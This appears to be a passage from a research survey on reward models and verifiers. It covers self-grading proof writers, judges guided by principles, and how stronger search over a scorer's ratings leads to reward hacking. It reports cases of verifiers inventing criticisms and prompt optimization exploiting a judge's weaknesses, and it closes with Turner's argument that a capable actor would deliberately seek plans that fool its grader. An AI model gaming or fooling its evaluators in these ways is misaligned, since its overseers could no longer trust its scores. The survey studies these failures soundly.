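Mathematicians scored a set of proofs by this rubric, and the verifier received a reward of 1 − |s′ − s| for predicting s′ when the mathematicians' score was s. It could therefore get full reward by giving a bad proof the right score but inventing the criticisms. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the criticisms were real, and multiplied the reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

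They then trained the proof writer to grade itself. If its output has the right format, its reward is

R = 0.76 · (proof score) + 0.24 · (accuracy of its own score) · (quality of its own criticism)

If the proof is worthless, a model that gives it a score of 1 gets a reward of 0, while one that reports the failure and explains it properly gets 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1.

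Before this training, the model tended to pass its own flawed proofs. Afterwards, the attempts it scored highest out of 32 were clearly better than the average attempt. One weakness is that the team's own verifier measured this improvement, though human experts also graded the top proofs from the competitions. The experiments don't include a classifier verifier.

If a user edits the rubric to allow citations of well-known theorems, the model could follow the new rule or keep deducting points for such citations, because every score in training followed the old rule. These experiments can't show which it would do, since they all use the original rubric.

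### Principles that the model writes

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM. For each question, it reads the candidate answers, writes new principles for judging them, criticises each answer against those principles, and gives each a score from 1 to 10. When there are several answers, training gives a reward of 1 if the answer labelled best gets the highest score and −1 otherwise. The principles themselves aren't labelled, so training favours whichever ones lead the model to score that answer highest.

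The researchers built several scorers on the same model, Gemma-2-27B, and tested them on four sets of comparisons:

| Scorer | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy on tasks with checkable answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without the new training | 67.8 | 58.8 |
| Classifier | 68.6 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one run | 69.9 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 runs, worst half discarded | 72.8 | 63.2 |

DeepSeek-GRM has the best average, but the classifier scores much higher where answers can be checked. Liu and colleagues gave each baseline whatever training data suited it, so the first row is not quite a plain prompted judge. Writing principles seems to help, since accuracy fell from 69.9 to 67.5 percent without that step.

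The goal is now in plain text, but the model generates that text from its weights. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLBFF* that users of such a model can't specify or swap the criteria. The text is still useful because it shows them the model's stated standard.

Liu and colleagues also gave principles to models without this training. On difficult chat comparisons, Gemma-2-27B got 59.1 percent right with no principles, 64.0 with its own, and 68.0 with principles from GPT-4o. However, the researchers had kept only the GPT-4o principles that led to the right verdict, so some may have hinted at the answer.

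Two systems differ in whether people can edit the goal as text. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), a judge that proposes its own rubric learns from a copy of itself that also sees an expert's rubric. The expert's rubric shapes the weights but is absent when the judge is in use, so a user has nothing to edit. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains one model to write the rubric and another to apply it. The second model gives yes-or-no verdicts, which a formula combines using preset weights. The rubric passes between the models as text, so a developer can replace it before the second model applies it.

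### Principles that the user supplies

*RewardAnything* comes closest to a trained verifier whose goal anyone can rewrite. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 principles for it, such as preferring concise language without jargon, then trained the model on 150 and tested it on the other 50. The model reads a principle, a request and several answers, reasons in writing, then scores and ranks the answers. A panel of four large models ranked the answers in about 4,000 training examples, and reinforcement learning rewarded the model mainly for agreeing with those rankings.

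The base model was Qwen3-8B. These are the results on the unseen principles:

| Scorer | Pairs ranked correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning (RewardAnything) | 81.9 |
| Qwen3-8B after supervised fine-tuning on the same data | 62.3 |
| Best of three classifiers | 71.4 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 82.5 |

A small trained model nearly matched a much stronger prompted one on criteria absent from its training. The classifier learned only one implicit standard in training, yet its 71.4 percent was as good as the prompted Qwen model's score, so many of the principles must favour answers that are good by ordinary standards anyway. Only results well above 71 percent are good evidence that a scorer follows the principle.

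The same panel, which included GPT-4.1, produced both the training and test rankings. This probably helped both leading scorers, although human annotators checked the test rankings and removed the doubtful ones.

A written principle can also counter a bias toward long, nicely formatted answers. The hard cases in the RM-Bench benchmark pair a short correct answer with a longer, nicely formatted wrong one. With a principle that put accuracy before presentation, RewardAnything got 84.4 percent of them right and the untrained Qwen3-8B got 74.4 percent. Six classifiers got between 35 and 56 percent. Wang and colleagues object to how Yu and colleagues averaged their results on this benchmark, but a different average would hardly close that gap.

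Wang and colleagues drew 1,414 distinct principles from people's written comments on answers. Over half were a single word, such as "clarity". Their verifiers receive a principle and judge whether an answer satisfies it. Some output only a number, so a verifier can read its goal as text without writing any.

In more recent designs, the verifier can judge or revise the rubric it is given. The verifier in *C2* (2026) first judges whether the rubric is helpful or misleading. *AdaPRA* (2026) describes a scorer for data-science agents that takes rubrics as input and can revise them. Both features protect against badly written rubrics, but a verifier may also judge a user's unusual criterion misleading, or revise it, because it differs from what the verifier learned to treat as reasonable.

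### Does training narrow what a judge will follow?

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that fine-tuning turns a judge into a "task-specific classifier". They tested four judges built on models from the Llama family. JudgeLM's score on another judge's test fell from 68 to 41 percent when the prompt included worked examples. Two of the judges kept to the format they had learned even when prompted to explain before giving a verdict.

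In the most relevant test, Huang and colleagues changed the criterion by having two judges, Auto-J and Prometheus, assess factual accuracy and toxicity. They tried both a prompt written for each aspect and the judge's original general prompt. The specific prompt made almost no difference, and the researchers inferred that the judges had lost the ability to understand instructions.

That inference is too strong. Prometheus scored between 44 and 53 percent on the factual tests with either prompt, which is about what guessing would give, and a judge that can't do a task will score about the same however the prompt is worded. Auto-J's score on a safety test rose from 72 to 87 percent with the safety prompt, so that prompt did have an effect. The judges were also compared with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rather than with the models they were built from, so the comparison can't show what fine-tuning took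 away.

Yu and colleagues made that missing comparison and found evidence of narrowing under one kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates finished judgements, lowered Qwen3-8B's score on new principles from 71.3 to 62.3 percent, even though the training data contained 150 different principles. Reinforcement learning on the same data raised the score by more than 10 points. Yu and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model memorised its examples. The result comes from one small model, but it suggests that varying the text in training isn't enough and that the training method also matters.

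A newer result also counts against narrowing as a general rule. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) tested a trained judge on 398 pairs of answers, changing one criterion in its rubric to favour a particular answer in each pair. The judge's preference moved towards that answer by an average of 4.58 in log-odds, enough to raise a 50 percent chance of choosing it to 99 percent.

Judges without such training are an imperfect baseline. The small prompted model that Bagaria and colleagues tested usually kept its verdict when the criterion was reversed, and *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found frontier models imposing requirements that weren't in the rubric.

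A strong general model may be the better choice for a developer who can afford one. In *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 86.4 percent on a set of preference benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter classifier averaged 76.5, a new generative verifier 75.1, and a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM 65.2. But such benchmarks mostly measure agreement with fixed labels, which suits classifiers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on one such benchmark, yet training with it produced better models.

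### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean is the extreme case of a verifier that takes its goal as input. The goal is a formal statement, and Lean accepts only a proof of exactly that statement. For the jacket, the statement could be 80 × 3/4 × 11/10 = 66. If the jacket costs 120 dollars, the user can change the statement to 120 × 3/4 × 11/10 = 99 without retraining or editing Lean, which then accepts only a proof of the new statement.

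However, the statement is a task input, and the criterion is always a valid proof of it. Some criteria, such as a target of 24 or 36, can be written into the statement, because Lean can check a claim like "some expression using 4, 9, 10 and 13 once each equals 36". Kindness can't be written this way, nor can a preference for the more instructive of two valid proofs, which needs a second scorer.

The rest of the search may still need training to cope with a new theorem. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, keeps a state containing the current goal and the facts already proved. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes its reward as 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) likewise trains a model on Lean's feedback about complete proofs.

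According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaProof can also run another round of reinforcement learning on a single theorem and its variants. The new statement redirects the search immediately, and the extra training makes the search better at proving it.

Someone also has to write the statement. AlphaProof's developers fine-tuned a language model to translate about a million problems into Lean, and a translation can be wrong. If the model turned the jacket problem into 80 × 85/100 = 68, repeating the mistake of merging the percentages, Lean would accept a valid proof and the shopper would have the wrong price. A person or another model has to compare the statement with the original question to catch that error.

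## Does the goal hold when the search pushes hard on the score?

A search that returns the top-scoring candidate tends to return one that the scorer has overrated. Each score is the candidate's true quality plus an error. If all the candidates are equally good, the winner is simply the one with the largest error, and adding candidates makes the largest error bigger even though the scorer stays the same. With independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, the expected overestimate grows like this:

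| Equally good candidates | Winner's expected overestimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

In this example no candidate was better than another, so the error only gives a false impression of the answer. Suppose instead that quality varies as much as the errors do. The best-scoring of 100 candidates then has an expected score 3.55 above average, half of it real quality and half error. The search gains 1.77 in quality, where a perfect scorer would have gained 2.51. If the errors were three times as large, the search would still gain 0.79. Noise of this kind reduces the gain from searching, but on average it never makes the result worse than picking a candidate at random.

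A bigger search can lower the quality of the answer if the scorer's largest errors tend to favour bad candidates. This can also happen if the scorer greatly overrates a few candidates, because a large pool will probably contain one of them, and it will win regardless of its quality. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where the score keeps rising while true quality falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that this happens with best-of-n when n is large.

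### A predicted limit on beam width

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derive a width beyond which they expect beam search to do harm. They consider one step of the search, with n candidates of which only one is right. The right candidate is better than the others by Δ, and every score has a normal error of standard deviation σ. The right candidate's expected score equals its true quality, because it is a single draw. The best-scoring wrong candidate is the luckiest of n − 1, which raises its expected score by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). This bonus cancels the right candidate's advantage when the pool reaches

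n̂ = 1 + exp( Δ² / 2σ² ).

In the experiments, a beam of width k produces k² candidates at each step, so the predicted limit on the width is the square root of n̂, rounded down.

| Δ / σ | Largest useful pool | Largest useful width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

Reducing the scorer's error from half the gap to a third of it therefore raises the limit from 2 to 9. Dalal and colleagues conclude that developers should improve the scorer before widening the beam.

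The formula is a poor predictor of the pool size at which searching starts to do harm. With Δ equal to σ, a pool of 16 candidates is far above the limit of 2.6, yet the right candidate still gets the top score about 26 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for a random pick. The derivation compares the right candidate with the highest-scoring wrong one, but without a search the proposer would usually have written a wrong one anyway. Dalal and colleagues describe the limit as a lower bound on the safe width, since a beam keeps several candidates and a real pool may contain several right ones.

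The experiments used 5,975 questions in ten subjects and two scorers. One scored the proposer's text by perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to the proposer itself, with more predictable text scoring higher. The other was a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Proposer | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
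|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PRM | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PRM | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | PRM | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

With perplexity, no beam wider than 1 helped, and two of the proposers got worse. Those declines are somewhat uncertain, because the standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. With the PRM, a trained verifier, all three proposers did best at width 4, the widest beam the researchers had the resources to test. They did not observe a width at which using it made results worse.

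If perplexity did make the answers worse, independent noise can't be the whole explanation. Familiar text scores better on perplexity, and common mistakes are familiar, so the errors in the score probably favour certain wrong answers. Dalal and colleagues traced one biology question in which the right branch scored 0.009 lower than a wrong one. In 44 percent of the selections they examined in that subject, the top two scores were less than 0.1 apart. They also examined 25 questions that Mistral got right without a search and wrong at width 4. The wrong answer had the higher score every time, but this is weak evidence about the cause, since a wider search finds higher scores by design.

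Beam search can fail even when its scorer is exact. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs problems in which it misses the best answer unless the beam is extremely wide. In one of them, where the solution has 20 steps, beam search fails at every width up to 512.

### True reward rises, then falls

The best-known measurements of this effect are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They had it label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the labels. Next they ran best-of-n with a proxy as the scorer and used the gold model to score the answers the proxy picked. As n increased, the gold reward rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy's scores kept rising.

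For best-of-n, the gold reward followed the curve

R = d (α − βd), with d = √( ln n − (n − 1)/n ).

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the proposer, α is the initial rate of gain, and β determines how soon the gain turns into a loss. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the best number of candidates, n, would be about 147, and with about 24 million the result would be no better than without a search. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

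Proxies that were larger or had more training data held up better. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger proposer gained less from the search, but it barely changed the d at which gold reward peaked or the gap between proxy and gold scores. This suggests that the errors came mainly from the proxy, although the experiment covered only two proposer sizes.

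Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal noise would never make the gold reward fall. They attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn to reward length, and a hard enough search will return very long answers that are no better. The verifier's weights and stated goal are unchanged, but the effective objective has moved from quality towards length. Dalal and colleagues cite this experiment as consistent with their noise mechanism, but Gao and colleagues' explanation fits the fall better.

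In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how the peak gain depends on the amount of training data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates. The peak gain grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to that, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40 percent.

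For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation and plain ln M explained 99.0 percent, so the two are hard to tell apart. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57 percent. The evidence for slow growth is therefore strong, but its exact form remains uncertain. Their theory also implies that developers can increase the number of candidates roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. The theory gives an upper bound on the gain but doesn't predict a fall after the peak.

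The kind of training matters as well as the amount. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* compared PRMs in beam searches with 16, 32 and 48 candidates per step, all using the same proposer. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels in place of real step labels did much worse than the others, and its accuracy varied more as the search widened.

Both experiments with gold models treated the gold model's ratings as the truth. Aouad and colleagues also trained some proxies on randomly noisy labels, about a third of which favoured the answer the gold model rated lower, and the highest gain still grew in much the same way. But real labellers also make mistakes that aren't random, such as choosing an answer that only looks good, and a search can exploit those mistakes. Gao and colleagues note that their curves don't account for this.

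### Does a prompted judge degrade sooner than a trained verifier?

It is unknown whether prompted judges or trained verifiers degrade sooner as the search pushes harder on the score. A matched test would take one model, prompt one copy to judge and train another, and have both choose among the same candidates by the same criterion, enlarging the pool until true quality fell. No such test has turned up. The beam-width experiment used perplexity, which involves no prompt or question, so it did not test prompted judgement. Both experiments with gold models used only trained scorers. The closest is the JETTS benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, but it always used ten candidates, and nearly all its judges had extra training.

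Prompted judges have the same kind of problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports cases from working systems in which automatic prompt optimization exploited weaknesses in the judge that scored the results. Fixed checks run by ordinary programs contained the damage.

A prompted judge might degrade later than a trained verifier because it distinguishes less finely between answers. When Zhou and colleagues asked judges to rate answers from 1 to 5, many of the ten answers got a 4 or 5, and the most lenient judges consistently gave all ten the same high score. If the search breaks such ties at random, enlarging the pool mostly adds more ties, which limits both the benefit and the harm. Comparing answers in pairs worked better, but it takes 45 comparisons for 10 answers and 4,950 for 100.

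Errors that the scorer shares with the proposer are harder to escape. A model that wrongly merges a discount and a tax into "15% off" will tend to approve that step as well as write it, and drawing more samples produces more copies of the same mistake. Prompted self-evaluation is the most exposed to this because the proposer and scorer have the same weights. Perplexity is an extreme case, since the score is computed from the proposer's own token probabilities. A separate trained verifier can also share the proposer's mistakes if it has a similar base model. No experiment found so far has measured how much these errors overlap in matched prompted and trained scorers either.

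Ordinary judging benchmarks can hide the difficulty because they often pair answers from different models, so a judge can succeed by recognising a better style. In a search, the same model writes all the candidates. On one such benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter judge was only 4 percent less accurate than its 70-billion-parameter version, but in JETTS it was far less helpful at choosing among ten answers. Zhou and colleagues also read the judges' comments on more than 100 revised answers. Some judges gave high marks to answers with real mistakes because the answers were easy to follow, and criticised correct answers for minor points of style. A scorer that takes its instructions as text can also be influenced by text in the candidates.

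Averaging scorers helps to the extent that their errors differ. If the errors are independent, averaging four scorers halves the standard deviation of the error, and the winner's expected overestimate among 100 equally good candidates falls from 2.51 to 1.25. If the errors of any two scorers have a correlation of 0.5, the overestimate falls only to 1.98 with four scorers, and adding more scorers can't bring it below 1.77.

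Averaging one model's scores across several prompts should cancel some of the effects of wording but leave any error that comes from missing knowledge. Verifiers trained on the same labels will share the mistakes in those labels. Consistent with this, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites experiments in which averaging or otherwise combining reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. It proposes pessimism instead, which generally means marking down candidates whose scores are uncertain. Evidence is missing on whether averaging across prompts still helps as the pool grows.

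*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers a more drastic remedy for a very noisy scorer. The search ends by selecting the surviving solution to which the proposer assigns the highest probability. This keeps the scorer's errors out of the final choice, but it also keeps out the scorer's goal.

### Turner's argument against maximising a rating

In best-of-n, the search picks out the scorer's errors by accident. Alex Turner, who helped write the formal definition of retargetability, argued in 2022 that some proposed AI systems would look for such errors on purpose. In these designs an "actor" proposes plans, a "grader" rates them, and developers try to give the actor one aim, which is to find the plan with the highest rating. Turner's example is an AI whose developers want it to make diamonds. The argument runs roughly as follows:

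1. The actor wants a high rating, and diamonds matter to it only as a way of getting one.
2. Nobody can build a grader that is accurate on every possible plan, so some plans will get very high ratings without producing diamonds.
3. A capable actor has a reason to search for those plans, and will choose one if its rating is higher than that of any honest plan.
4. A smarter grader, or several graders, would not remove this reason. Turner was about 95 percent confident that developers would not manage to secure a grader against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 percent confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter.

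Turner concluded that developers should give up on such designs and try to make an AI that values diamonds themselves. As an illustration, Turner imagined a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. A child who wants only her good opinion has a reason to deceive her, while one who values hard work can still make mistakes but has no reason to look for ways to be fooled. Turner did not object to comparing a few plans and choosing the best, or to using ratings as feedback in training.

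Shah called the argument important but doubted that instilling values avoids the problem, since that can also go slightly wrong. The child might come to value challenging work, enrol in harder and harder courses, and get worse and worse grades. An AI whose trainers once mistook a picture of diamonds for real ones might learn to value pictures. Shah argued that both approaches select strongly for something, and both fail if the target is a little off. Turner replied that imperfect values can still lead to good results because the agent isn't looking for their flaws, whereas a single badly overrated plan is enough to ruin a system that maximises ratings.

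Another commenter defended Turner by arguing that his preferred design needs fewer things to go right. The actor needs the right aim in either design, but the design with a grader also needs a grader that the actor can't fool. Shah answered that both requirements come from one problem, the difficulty of judging an AI's plans accurately. Trainers must be able to do that to instil the right values, and if they can, they already have a good grader. Such a grader could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself. The commenter accepted that Turner's design was not obviously better, but still found it more promising.

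Another objection was that anyone who considers more plans, whatever their motive, is more likely to find an excellent one, but also more likely to find one that only seems excellent. Turner argued that the motive matters, because a person who wants diamonds would not want the most overrated plan.

This last objection seems the most relevant to searches run outside the model. In best-of-n, the proposer usually isn't given the score and isn't trying to raise it, yet Gao and colleagues found that true reward falls when n is large enough. The number of candidates and the pattern of the scorer's errors can cause this fall even if the proposer has no motive to exploit the scorer. Turner's concern applies more directly when developers train the proposer to get high scores. Gao and colleagues also tried this, using reinforcement learning, and true reward again rose and then fell, though it peaked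 higher than with best-of-n. But their proposers were GPT-3 models, which they considered too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned that their curves might not hold for more capable models.
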